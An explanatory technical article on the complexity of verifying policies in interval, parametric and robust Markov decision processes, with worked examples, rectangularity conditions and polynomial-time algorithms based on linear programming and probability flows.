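# Verifying policies when transition probabilities are uncertain: the complexity of interval, parametric and robust Markov decision processes

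## What does it mean to verify a policy when its transition probabilities are uncertain?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world with random outcomes. A policy is the rule that chooses the agent's actions. Verifying a policy means proving that it meets a stated target, such as a drone reaching its destination with probability at least 0.9. Classical verification algorithms use the exact probability of every outcome to compute the overall chance of success.

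In practice, transition probabilities are estimates. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that the best policy can be very sensitive to them. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, regards such uncertainty as inevitable in systems with physical and AI components, and notes that it makes many existing algorithms inapplicable. The usual remedy is to replace the single model with a set of models and require that the target hold in all of them. The computational complexity of checking this depends on how the set is described and on the exact question asked about it.

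### The model with exact probabilities

A *Markov chain* consists of a finite set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state. For example, suppose a delivery robot is pushing against a stiff door. Each time it pushes, it gets through to its goal with probability 0.8, fails to open the door and tries again with probability 0.1, and jams permanently with probability 0.1.

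The *reachability probability* is the probability of eventually reaching a target state. The robot at the door gets through at once with probability 0.8 and returns to where it started with probability 0.1, so its reachability probability $p$ satisfies $p = 0.8 + 0.1p$, which gives $p = 8/9 \approx 0.889$. Larger chains have one such equation per state.

An MDP adds a choice of actions in each state, and every action has its own distribution over next states. Suppose the robot can also take a detour of three steps, which ends at the goal with probability 0.95 and in a jam with probability 0.05. A *policy* chooses an action in each state. It is *memoryless* if its choice depends only on the current state, as in "always push" and "always detour". If a policy has memory, its choice may also depend on earlier steps. For example, "push once, then take the detour if the door held" reaches the goal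 with probability $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.895$. A policy may also randomise, for example by tossing a coin between the door and the detour. Fixing a memoryless policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. With exact probabilities, some memoryless policy without randomisation always achieves the highest reachability probability. Here that policy is "always detour", which reaches the goal with probability 0.95.

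Many problems care about when things happen as well as whether they do. The *discounted reward* of a policy is the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Give the robot a reward of 1 in the step that brings it to the goal, and set $\gamma = 0.9$. "Always detour" then earns $0.9^2 \times 0.95 \approx 0.77$. "Always push" earns $v = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times v$, or about 0.88, so under this measure the door is the better choice.

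Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no problems, so researchers restate these computations as *threshold questions* about whether the value is at least a given number. For example, the answer to "Does the robot reach its goal with probability at least 0.9?" is no for "always push" and yes for "always detour".

### Three ways to write down the uncertainty

An *uncertainty set* is the set of all transition functions that the true model might have. Researchers often imagine an opponent, *nature*, who picks from this set the transition probabilities that are worst for the agent. The *robust value* of a policy $\pi$ is what it achieves under that worst pick, written $\inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{P}$. Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, $P$ is a transition function, and $V$ is either the reachability probability or the discounted reward.

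The simplest way to describe the uncertainty is with intervals. In an *interval MDP*, each transition probability lies between two bounds, and the probabilities out of a state must still sum to 1. If each of the robot's three probabilities at the door can be off by 0.05, then in the worst case it gets through with probability 0.75 and jams with probability 0.15, and its chance of ever reaching the goal drops to $0.75/0.90 \approx 0.833$. In the best case these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05, and the chance rises to about 0.944. The idea goes back to *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991), which labelled transitions with sets of allowed probabilities as a way to specify systems. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) put upper and lower bounds on the transition probabilities and rewards of MDPs. The bounds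 were intended for uncertain models, and also for large exact models that are simplified by merging similar states and keeping only the range of their probabilities.

Intervals treat every unknown probability separately, but several unknowns often have a common cause, such as a wet floor that makes a robot slip in every corridor. A *parametric Markov chain* represents such links by writing its transition probabilities as polynomials in unknown parameters, such as $x$, $1-x$ or $xy$, where the same parameter may appear on many transitions. A parametric MDP does the same for a model with actions. Only parameter values that turn every polynomial into a valid probability are allowed. Among these, the *graph-preserving* values keep the probability of every possible transition above zero. If a transition has probability $x$, setting $x = 0$ removes it and can change which states the chain can reach.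 Parametric chains came into use in the 2000s. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) motivates them by noting that an interval model lets a coin's bias change with the internal memory of the agent that flips it, although a real coin's bias does not depend on that memory.

A *robust MDP*, the general case, is an MDP with any uncertainty set, judged by its worst case. The set may be a short list of complete models, such as one for each environment a robot might face. It may also be a polytope, which is the region defined by a system of linear inequalities, or a ball around an estimate. An $L_1$ ball, for example, limits the sum of the absolute errors in one distribution, whereas intervals limit each error separately. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), trace the model back to work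 from 1973. Its present form dates from 2005, when Nilim and El Ghaoui published their paper and *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) was published after circulating as a report for three years. Both papers build their uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions around estimated probabilities.

None of these descriptions say how likely the models in the set are. If we know a probability distribution over the models, we can require less of a policy, such as that it succeed in models that together have 99% of the probability. The worst-case reading doesn't need this distribution, but it can be overly cautious because it ignores how likely each model is.

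### One shared unknown against two separate ones

A two-step process is enough to show the difference between shared parameters and intervals. A procedure flips a coin twice and succeeds if the first flip lands heads and the second lands tails. The coin lands heads with an unknown probability $x$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$, so the first step succeeds with probability $x$ and the second with probability $1-x$.

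With $x$ shared, the success probability is $x(1-x)$. It is largest at $x = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and smallest at the two ends of the interval, where it equals $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. Uncertainty about the coin changes the success probability by at most 0.01, because a bias that makes one step more likely to succeed makes the other less likely to.

An interval model of the same process lets each step succeed with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. These bounds are correct for each step alone, but nature may now pick 0.4 for both steps or 0.6 for both, so the success probability ranges from 0.16 to 0.36. The width of this range has grown from 0.01 to 0.20, although the bounds on the single steps are the same.

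If we plot the success probability of the first step against that of the second, the intervals allow every point in a square, while the shared parameter allows only the diagonal on which the two probabilities sum to 1. The extreme values 0.16 and 0.36 occur at the two corners that this diagonal misses.

Any guarantee that holds on the whole square also holds for the real coin, because the square contains the diagonal. However, the interval model cannot prove some guarantees that are true. For example, the procedure succeeds with probability at least 0.2 for every coin in the range, but the interval model cannot prove this because its worst case is 0.16. The interval model can also wrongly show that an outcome is possible. It allows a success probability of 0.3, which no coin in the range can achieve.

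### Rectangular and non-rectangular sets

The square in this picture gives *rectangular* uncertainty sets their name. An uncertainty set is rectangular if nature can choose independently in different places, so that the whole set is a product of smaller, local sets. Iyengar, who took the notion from the economists Epstein and Schneider, calls it a sort of independence assumption and cautions that it is not always appropriate. Researchers distinguish two versions.

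In an *(s,a)-rectangular* set, nature chooses independently for every pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$. Interval MDPs have such sets. In an *s-rectangular* set, the choices in different states are independent, but the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. A set that is not s-rectangular is *non-rectangular*. The coin example is non-rectangular because the same unknown $x$ governs the transitions out of two states.

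The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, illustrates rectangularity on a small model with three unknowns: $u$ for action $a$ in a first state, $v$ for action $b$ in the same state, and $w$ for an action in another state. If each unknown may lie anywhere in $[0.1, 0.9]$, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If $u$ is instead restricted to $[0.1, 0.4]$ and $v$ must equal $2u$, the two actions of the first state depend on each other, so the set is s-rectangular but no longer (s,a)-rectangular. If $w$ must also equal $u$, there is a dependence between different states, so the set is non-rectangular.

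Grand-Clément gives a practical test for s-rectangularity. For any two models in the set, combining the transitions out of some states in the first with the transitions out of the remaining states in the second must give a model that is also in the set. The coin example fails this test. The first step of the model with $x = 0.4$ and the second step of the model with $x = 0.6$ both succeed with probability 0.4, and no single coin behaves like that.

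When the transition probabilities of a state's actions depend on each other, a randomised policy can also do better than always playing one action. In another example from Suilen and colleagues' survey, action $a$ gives a reward of 50 with probability $x$ and 100 otherwise, while action $b$ gives 100 with probability $x$ and 50 otherwise. The unknown $x$ lies in $[0.1, 0.9]$. The worst-case expected reward is 55 for always playing $a$, at $x = 0.9$, and also 55 for always playing $b$, at $x = 0.1$. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected reward of 75 for every $x$, because any change in $x$ raises the expected reward of one action by as much as it lowers that of the other. This works only if nature must choose $x$ before the toss. Under an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature can choose a different $x$ for each action, which reduces the worst case for the coin toss to 55.

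### Four questions about all models and some models

"Is the policy safe despite the uncertainty?" can mean several things, which differ in where they place "all" and "some". In the robot example, each probability at the door has an error of 0.05, the detour's probability is exactly 0.95, and the target is to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9.

| Question | In symbols | Answer for the robot |
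|---|---|---|
| Does this one policy ("always push") meet the target in all models? | $\forall P:\ V^{\pi}_{P} \ge 0.9$ | No, the worst case is 0.833 |
| Do all policies meet the target in all models? | $\forall \pi\ \forall P:\ V^{\pi}_{P} \ge 0.9$ | No, "always push" fails |
| Does some policy meet the target in all models? | $\exists \pi\ \forall P:\ V^{\pi}_{P} \ge 0.9$ | Yes, "always detour" |
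| Is there some model in which "always push" meets the target? | $\exists P:\ V^{\pi}_{P} \ge 0.9$ | Yes, the best case is 0.944 |

The *fixed-policy check* determines whether a given policy meets the threshold in every model, by comparing the policy's robust value with the threshold. A safety guarantee needs this check when the policy already exists and is about to be used. If a user or a scheduler will choose the actions instead of the designer, the guarantee has to cover all policies as well as all models. If the designer is still looking for a policy, the task is *robust synthesis*, which means determining whether a single policy can meet the threshold in every model. A policy found this way passes the fixed-policy check by construction.

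Robust synthesis requires one policy that works for all models, which is a stronger requirement than having, for each model, some policy that works. In the example with rewards of 50 and 100, for every value of $x$, one of the two pure actions has an expected reward of at least 75, so an agent that knew $x$ could always earn that much. Without knowing $x$, and without randomising, the agent can guarantee only 55.

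When parameters describe the models, asking whether some model meets the target is called *parameter synthesis*. A yes guarantees nothing about the other models, so the question suits an engineer who can set the parameters. Junges and colleagues illustrate both this question and the question whether all models meet the target with a procedure of Knuth and Yao that imitates a six-sided die by repeated coin flips. With fair coins, the outcome "two" has probability 1/6. In a variant that alternates between a coin with heads probability 2/5 and a coin with heads probability 7/10, it has probability 1/10. Suppose the specification requires the probability of "two" to be more than 3/20. An engineer who can choose the coins wants to know whether some pair meets the specification, and the fair pair does. An engineer who cannot choose them, and knows only that their heads probabilities lie between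 2/5 and 3/5, needs to know whether every pair does. Not every pair does, since heads probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5 give about 0.126.

The two kinds of question are connected because a claim about all models is false exactly when some model violates it. A method that finds parameter values with a desired property can therefore refute a guarantee by finding values that push the success probability below the threshold. If it can prove that no such values exist, it establishes the guarantee. For models with actions, one must also specify whether the policy can adapt to the parameters. In the variant of parameter synthesis that Suilen and colleagues contrast with robust MDPs, some parameter values must make every policy succeed, whereas in robust synthesis some policy must succeed in every model.

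### How to measure the difficulty

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by the resources an algorithm needs as the input grows. For a Markov model, input size is measured by the number of states, actions and transitions, together with the digits needed to write all the model's numbers.

**P** is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size. Problems in P are usually called "efficiently solvable".

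**NP** contains the problems in which every yes-answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which means deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. A proposed trip is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one efficiently in every network.

In **coNP**, the counterpart of NP, every no-answer has a short, checkable proof. Deciding whether a network has no such round trip is a coNP problem, because a single trip proves that the answer is no. Checking a guarantee over all models resembles a coNP problem if a bad model can be written down in few digits, because a single bad model refutes the guarantee.

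**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes P, NP and coNP. Most researchers believe it is strictly larger than each of them, though nobody has proved this.

**ETR**, named after the existential theory of the reals, is the class of problems that can be translated in polynomial time into deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability $x$ might have to satisfy $0.4 \le x \le 0.6$ and $x(1-x) \ge 0.3$, a system with no solution. ETR contains NP because the equation $x(1-x) = 0$ forces $x$ to be 0 or 1, which lets real variables encode yes-or-no choices. ETR is itself contained in PSPACE.

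We distinguish ETR from NP because a real solution may have no short exact description in digits. For example, Grand-Clément constructs a robust MDP with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2 in which the best memoryless policy must play one action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.732$, which is irrational even though every number in the input is rational.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would let us solve every problem in NP efficiently. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it, which determines its difficulty up to polynomial factors. Hardness proofs usually show how to turn any instance of a known hard problem into a Markov model whose threshold question has the same answer.

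The running time of a polynomial-time algorithm may grow with the number of digits in the input, so a probability of 0.8999999 may take more steps to process than one of 0.9. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) calls a polynomial-time algorithm *strongly polynomial* if the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the dimensions of the input, such as the numbers of states and actions, and the lengths of the intermediate numbers stay polynomial. Some results hold only for a fixed discount factor, and their bounds may grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

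The two descriptions of the coin lead to problems of very different complexity. An algorithm can check a fixed policy against independent intervals in polynomial time, whereas parameter synthesis for Markov chains with shared parameters is ETR-complete.

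## Why can a fixed policy be checked against probability intervals in polynomial time?

A fixed memoryless policy determines the agent's action in every state, so only nature still chooses, by picking a distribution within that action's intervals. Nature's problem is therefore itself a Markov decision process, in which the actions are the allowed distributions and the aim is to minimize the agent's value.

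Robust synthesis is harder because the agent maximises the value while nature minimises it, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem in general. Fixing the policy leaves nature as the only optimiser. An ordinary MDP also has one optimiser, and has been solvable in polynomial time for decades. The remaining difficulty is that nature has infinitely many choices in each state, whereas an ordinary MDP has finitely many actions. At the robot's door, nature may choose any probabilities within 0.05 of the estimates 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, as long as they sum to 1.

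### The robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy

Let $\mathcal{U}_s$ be the set of distributions that nature may choose in state $s$ under the policy, and let $R(s)$ be the reward that the policy earns there. For discounted reward, the robust value satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_s} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s').$$

The worst-case value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted worst-case expected value of the next state. Because intervals form a rectangular set, nature can minimise this expected value separately in each state. If the policy randomises, nature minimises separately for each action, and the results are averaged using the policy's probabilities.

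The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses for $V$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, their right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$, so repeatedly substituting a guess into the right-hand side, which is called *value iteration*, shrinks its error towards zero. Iyengar proved this property for the version of the equation that also maximises over actions.

For reachability, the equation has no rewards or discount factor, and the target states have value 1. At the robot's door, under nature's worst choice, the equation becomes $x = 0.75 + 0.10x$, which gives 0.833 as before. If the robot instead receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$, the same choice by nature gives $0.75/0.91 \approx 0.824$. This is below the exact model's 0.88 but above the detour's 0.77, so under discounting the door is still better than the detour even in the worst case.

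Without a discount factor, the equation may have many solutions. For example, a state that only returns to itself gives $x = x$, which holds for every number, although the probability of reaching the target from there is 0. Algorithms therefore first find all states from which nature can avoid the target forever, and set their values to 0. They start with all non-target states and repeatedly delete any state from which nature cannot keep the whole probability inside the remaining set. With intervals, nature can keep it inside exactly when the lower bounds of all successors outside the set are 0 and the upper bounds of those inside sum to at least 1.

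Value iteration is popular in practice, but its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the input, even with a sound stopping rule, so it does not prove that the check takes polynomial time. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, it can need about 2.3 million rounds to shrink the error tenfold. Each further 9 in $\gamma$ adds one digit to the input and multiplies the number of rounds by ten.

### How nature chooses in one state

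The minimum inside the Bellman equation is easy to compute for intervals. Suppose a state has three successors with values 1, 0.5 and 0, and nature must choose their probabilities from $[0.5, 0.8]$, $[0.1, 0.4]$ and $[0.1, 0.3]$. Each successor must receive at least its lower bound, and the lower bounds sum to 0.7, so nature has 0.3 left to distribute.

Nature minimizes the average by giving the spare probability to the worst successor first. The successor with value 0 can take 0.2 before it reaches its upper bound. The remaining 0.1 goes to the next worst successor, with value 0.5. The average is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.6$. For the best case, we fill the successors in the opposite order. The successor with value 1 can take all of the spare 0.3, and the average is 0.85.

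| Value of successor | Interval | Probability in the worst case | Probability in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average value | | 0.6 | 0.85 |

No other choice of probabilities gives a lower average. Moving a small probability $\delta$ from one successor to a worse one lowers the average by $\delta$ times the difference between their values. After the filling procedure no such move is possible, because every successor worse than the last one to receive spare probability is at its upper bound, and every better one is at its lower bound. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha proved the procedure correct in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties* (2006) and noted that it takes linear time once the successors are sorted. The order depends only on the current values, so sorting all the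 states once per round of value iteration is enough.

But the procedure needs the successors' values, which depend on nature's choices in other states. An exact method has to determine all the values and choices together.

### Why listing the vertices takes too long

The set of distributions that satisfy a state's intervals is a polytope, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum at a vertex, that is, at a corner. We could therefore replace nature's infinitely many options by the vertices and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. The example above has four:

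- (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with average value 0.85
- (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with average value 0.7
- (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), with average value 0.65
- (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with average value 0.6

At a vertex of an interval set, all probabilities except at most one equal their lower or upper bound. Sen and colleagues bound the number of vertices for $n$ successors by a multiple of $n\,2^{n-1}$, and the number can grow exponentially. For example, if $n$ is even and every successor has the interval $[0, 2/n]$, each vertex gives probability $2/n$ to exactly half of the successors and 0 to the others. There are then 184,756 vertices for 20 successors and about 138 billion for 40, although the input in the second case consists of only 40 intervals.

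The vertices still give upper bounds on the problem's complexity. Sen and colleagues showed that it is in PSPACE, since an algorithm can try nature's combinations of vertices one at a time, reusing the same memory. The problem is also in coNP, because if a policy fails, some choice of one vertex per state proves it, and an algorithm can check that proof by solving one system of linear equations. Neither argument gives an efficient way to find such a choice.

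### Linear programming without the full list

A *linear program* asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear inequalities, and algorithms solve such programs in polynomial time. The reachability check becomes a linear program with one variable $x_s$ per state:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s \le \sum_{s'} p(s')\,x_{s'} \ \text{ for every vertex } p \text{ of } \mathcal{U}_s,$$

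with $x_s = 1$ at the target. The inequalities require that the value of a state be no higher than what any of nature's options would give. The true worst-case probabilities satisfy them, and every other solution lies below the true values, so maximising the sum yields the right answer. The number of variables is small, but there is one inequality per vertex.

Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013), in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*, solved this program in polynomial time without writing it out. They used the *ellipsoid method*, which encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and tests whether its centre is a solution. If the centre violates an inequality, the method uses that inequality to rule out part of the ellipsoid and encloses the rest in a smaller one. The number of rounds depends on the number of variables and the length of the numbers,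 not on how many inequalities there are. The method therefore runs in polynomial time provided that a fast procedure can find a violated inequality whenever the centre is not a solution.

Such a procedure exists because nature's worst choice in each state gives the most restrictive inequality for that state. In the example with three successors, suppose the centre of the ellipsoid assigns the values 1, 0.5 and 0 to the successors and 0.65 to the state itself. Nature's worst choice gives 0.6, so the centre violates the inequality $x \le 0.5x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.3x_3$. Chen and colleagues find the worst choice with a small linear program in each state, but the sorting procedure would work equally well. Their printed program omits the preliminary step of setting $x_s = 0$ wherever nature can avoid the target. Without that step, the inequality for a state that only returns to itself would place no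 upper limit on that state's variable.

They also proved that the problem is P-complete. The proof turns any ordinary MDP into an interval chain by adding an intermediate state for each action and connecting the original state to these states with intervals $[0, 1]$. Nature can then imitate a choice of action by putting probability 1 on the corresponding intermediate state. The correspondence between nature's problem and an MDP therefore holds in both directions.

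### Turning infinitely many inequalities into a few

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, avoid it by deriving a linear program that is small enough to write out in full. The linear program handles discounted reward and any rectangular set, including intervals, in which linear inequalities describe the allowed distributions of each state.

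As before, the robust value is the largest solution of a system of inequalities:

$$V(s) \le R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \quad \text{for all } p \in \mathcal{U}_s.$$

Each state contributes infinitely many inequalities, one for each allowed distribution. They all hold exactly when the inequality holds for nature's minimum, so the task is to express in a short form that this minimum is large enough.

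For any number $\lambda$, the average of the successor values $v_i$ equals $\lambda + \sum_i p_i (v_i - \lambda)$, because the probabilities $p_i$ sum to 1. Each term is smallest when $p_i$ is set to its lower bound if $v_i$ is above $\lambda$ and to its upper bound if $v_i$ is below. The chosen bounds need not sum to 1, so the result is never larger than nature's minimum but may be smaller. In the three-successor example, $\lambda = 0$ gives a bound of 0.55, $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.5, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 0.6, which is exactly nature's minimum.

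By *duality*, the best such bound is always exact. The single number $\lambda = 0.5$ is enough to prove that the average is at least 0.6 for every allowed distribution. We can therefore replace a condition on all distributions with the condition that a suitable $\lambda$ exists, and a linear program can search for $\lambda$ as one more variable.

For a general polytope, write $\mathcal{U}_s = \{p : D_s p \le b_s\}$, where the matrix $D_s$ and the vector $b_s$ contain the coefficients of all the inequalities, including those that make the probabilities non-negative and make them sum to 1. Duality then gives

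$$\min_{D_s p \le b_s} \gamma\, V^{\top} p \;=\; \max \{ -b_s^{\top} w_s \;:\; D_s^{\top} w_s = -\gamma V,\ w_s \ge 0 \}.$$

The vector $w_s$ has one entry for each inequality that describes $\mathcal{U}_s$ and plays the role that $\lambda$ played in the example. Substituting the right-hand side for nature's minimum puts a maximum into the constraint, and we can drop the word "maximum", because the constraint holds for the best $w_s$ exactly when it holds for some $w_s$. The result is an ordinary linear program:

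$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } & \sum_s V(s) \\
\text{subject to, for every } s:\quad & V(s) + b_s^{\top} w_s \le R(s), \\
& D_s^{\top} w_s = -\gamma V, \\
& w_s \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

If each set has at most $m$ inequalities and the model has $n$ states, the program has at most $(m+1)n$ variables and $(2m+1)n$ constraints. Suilen and Pérez's encoding of intervals has $m = 3n + 2$, so a model with 100 states needs at most 30,300 variables and 60,500 constraints. By contrast, the set for a single state with 100 successors can have about $10^{29}$ vertices.

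The discount factor appears in the program only as a coefficient, so a value close to 1 requires a few more digits instead of millions of rounds of computation. The solution is an exact fraction that an algorithm can compare with the threshold. The program also serves as the evaluation step of robust policy iteration, a method for finding policies.

Suilen and Pérez extend the result to reachability only when the uncertainty set is graph-preserving, meaning that a transition possible in one of its models never has probability zero in another. They leave the other case open.

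### Probability as a flow

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction for fixed policies. Its program tracks how probability flows through the model and computes the worst-case probability of *safety*, which means never leaving a given set of safe states. Reachability can be put in the same form, because reaching a goal amounts to avoiding the states from which nature can keep the agent away from the goal forever.

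A preliminary step finds the states whose worst-case probability of success is exactly 0 or exactly 1, and makes them absorbing, so that a run which enters one stays there. This takes polynomial time. For the robot, the jam has value 0, the goal has value 1, and only the door remains undecided. Now pour one unit of probability into the starting state $s_0$ and let it flow until it ends up in absorbing states. For each undecided state $s$, the variable $x_s$ is the expected number of visits to $s$, and $f_{s,s'}$ is the expected number of moves from $s$ to $s'$. These quantities satisfy

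$$x_s = [s = s_0] + \sum_{s'} f_{s',s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s'} f_{s,s'} = x_s,$$

where $[s = s_0]$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and the sum over incoming flow covers the undecided states. The left equation requires that every visit either be the start or come from another move. The right one requires that every visit lead to exactly one move.

Nature's uncertainty set restricts the proportions in which the flow leaves a state. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $f_{s,s'}/x_s$, so the vector $f_s/x_s$ has to be an allowed distribution:

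$$D_s \frac{f_s}{x_s} \le b_s.$$

This inequality is not linear, because it divides one variable by another. However, the visit count $x_s$ is never negative, so multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality:

$$D_s f_s \le x_s b_s.$$

The entries of $D_s$ and $b_s$ are known numbers, so the new inequality is linear in $f_s$ and $x_s$. If $x_s = 0$, the state has no outgoing flow and the inequality holds. For an interval $[\ell, u]$, the inequality becomes $\ell x_s \le f_{s,s'} \le u x_s$. Nature minimises the total flow into the states with value 1.

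At the robot's door, the expected number of visits $x$ satisfies $x = 1 + f_{\text{retry}}$. The flow to the goal lies between $0.75x$ and $0.85x$, and the retry and jam flows each lie between $0.05x$ and $0.15x$. The robot always ends up at the goal or in the jam, so those two flows sum to 1. The flow to the goal is at least five times the flow to the jam, so its minimum is $5/6 \approx 0.833$. At this minimum, $x = 10/9$, and dividing the three flows by $x$ recovers the worst-case probabilities of 0.75 for the goal, 0.10 for a retry and 0.15 for a jam. If a policy fails the check, the program's solution therefore also gives a specific model in which the policy fails.

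To prove the method correct, Asadi and colleagues show that an optimal choice by nature produces a valid flow and that every valid flow yields a choice by nature by the same division. A flow may contain extra circulation that does not come from the starting state, but this can only add to the quantity that nature minimises, so it does not affect the minimum. The preliminary step matters because a run that moves among undecided states forever would make the visit counts infinite.

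The flow program is closely related to the program of Suilen and Pérez. The variables in the dual of their program are discounted visit counts and flows, which satisfy the same inequality $D_s f_s \le x_s b_s$ as in the flow program. Their program computes values for all states at once, while the flow program follows the probability from a single starting state.

The flow program extends to *parity objectives*, which can express requirements about infinite runs, such as "return to the charging station again and again". Each state has a number called its colour, and a run succeeds if the largest colour it visits infinitely often is even. Under a fixed policy, the algorithm looks for sets of states in which nature can keep the run forever while visiting every state of the set infinitely often. If the largest colour in such a set is odd, the set is losing, because nature can make the objective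 fail with certainty once the run enters it. If the largest colour is even, the algorithm removes the states with that colour and searches again among the rest. This finds all the losing sets in polynomial time. Almost every run eventually settles in a set where nature can keep it, so the worst-case probability of satisfying the objective equals the worst-case probability of avoiding the losing sets, which is a safety question.

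The 2026 experiments by Asadi and colleagues show when avoiding the vertices saves time. They searched for the best policy, using the flow program to evaluate each candidate, and compared this with a method that lists the vertices explicitly. On random models and an inventory problem, where the number of successors grows with the number of states, listing the vertices exceeded the 120-second limit at a few hundred states. The flow-based method handled up to about 1,200 states of the inventory problem. On a grid world where each action has at most three possible outcomes, listing the vertices was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states, because a set with three successors has few vertices.

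### Checking all policies at once

In the same year as Chen and colleagues' result, *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, by Puggelli, Li and colleagues, gave a polynomial-time result for models with a choice of actions. It answers a different question from robust synthesis, because under its definition a model satisfies "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9" if this holds for every policy and every choice by nature.

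To test such a requirement, the algorithm computes

$$\min_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,x_{s'}$$

in each state $s$, where $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ is the set of distributions for action $a$. Both minimisations push in the same direction, so the policy and nature act as a single opponent who picks an action together with a distribution. For an upper limit, such as "crash with probability at most 0.01", both operations become maximisations. Fixing the policy is the special case with one action per state. Robust synthesis would instead require a maximum over actions followed by a minimum over distributions.

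In *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014) relate these readings to different applications. They associate the work of Puggelli and colleagues with verifying parallel systems, where the actions represent the unpredictable order in which components run. In control synthesis, the designer chooses the actions and only the probabilities are adversarial. The robot meets its target of 0.9 in control synthesis by taking the detour, but misses it under the reading of Puggelli and colleagues.

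Puggelli and colleagues' method also handles convex sets that are not polytopes, such as ellipsoids around an estimate and *likelihood regions*, which contain the distributions under which the observed data would be sufficiently probable. It replaces nature's problem in each state by its dual, as in the derivation above. The result is again a linear program for intervals, but a convex program for curved sets. Algorithms solve the convex program to within an error $\varepsilon$ in time that grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the answer may be wrong if the true value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. The method also assumes that the uncertainty set is graph-preserving. If the requirement includes a deadline of $k$ steps, the running time grows with $k$ itself, and so exponentially with the number of digits in $k$.

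One of their case studies is a protocol in which several processes flip coins until they agree on a decision. They computed the minimum probability that all processes agree on a particular value. With fair coins, this probability rises towards 0.5 as the protocol's parameters make the processes wait longer before deciding. If one of four processes has a coin that may deviate from fairness by 1%, the minimum soon starts to fall as the wait grows. With a deviation of 15% it quickly drops to 0, possibly because a longer wait gives the faulty process more chances to interfere. Checking a version of the model with about 1.26 million states and transitions took 1,341 seconds in 2013. The model checker PRISM needed 2,047 seconds for the same model without uncertainty, though it was faster on some other instances.

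The second case study covers a home network whose devices choose their own addresses. Uncertainty about message loss made the worst-case probability of failing to get a valid address by the deadline up to about ten times higher. When the probability of picking a free address was also uncertain, it became up to about fifteen times higher.

### What the uncertainty set must look like

All of these algorithms rely on rectangularity, because they compute nature's worst choice in each state separately and then assume that nature can make all of those choices at once. For the coin with a shared unknown bias, the Bellman equation would therefore return the interval model's 0.16 instead of the true worst case of 0.24. The survey by Suilen and colleagues lists convexity and the type of rectangularity as the factors that determine the complexity of evaluating a policy. An s-rectangular set is sufficient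 for a fixed policy, because the policy's action probabilities are known and nature's joint choice for all actions of one state is therefore still a linear problem.

Convexity makes nature's problem in a single state easy to solve. If each successor's probability instead had to be either 0 or a number given for that successor, deciding whether any valid distribution exists would mean deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to exactly 1. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so even a single state would be hard. A short explicit list of distributions is easy to handle even though it is not convex, because an algorithm can try every entry.

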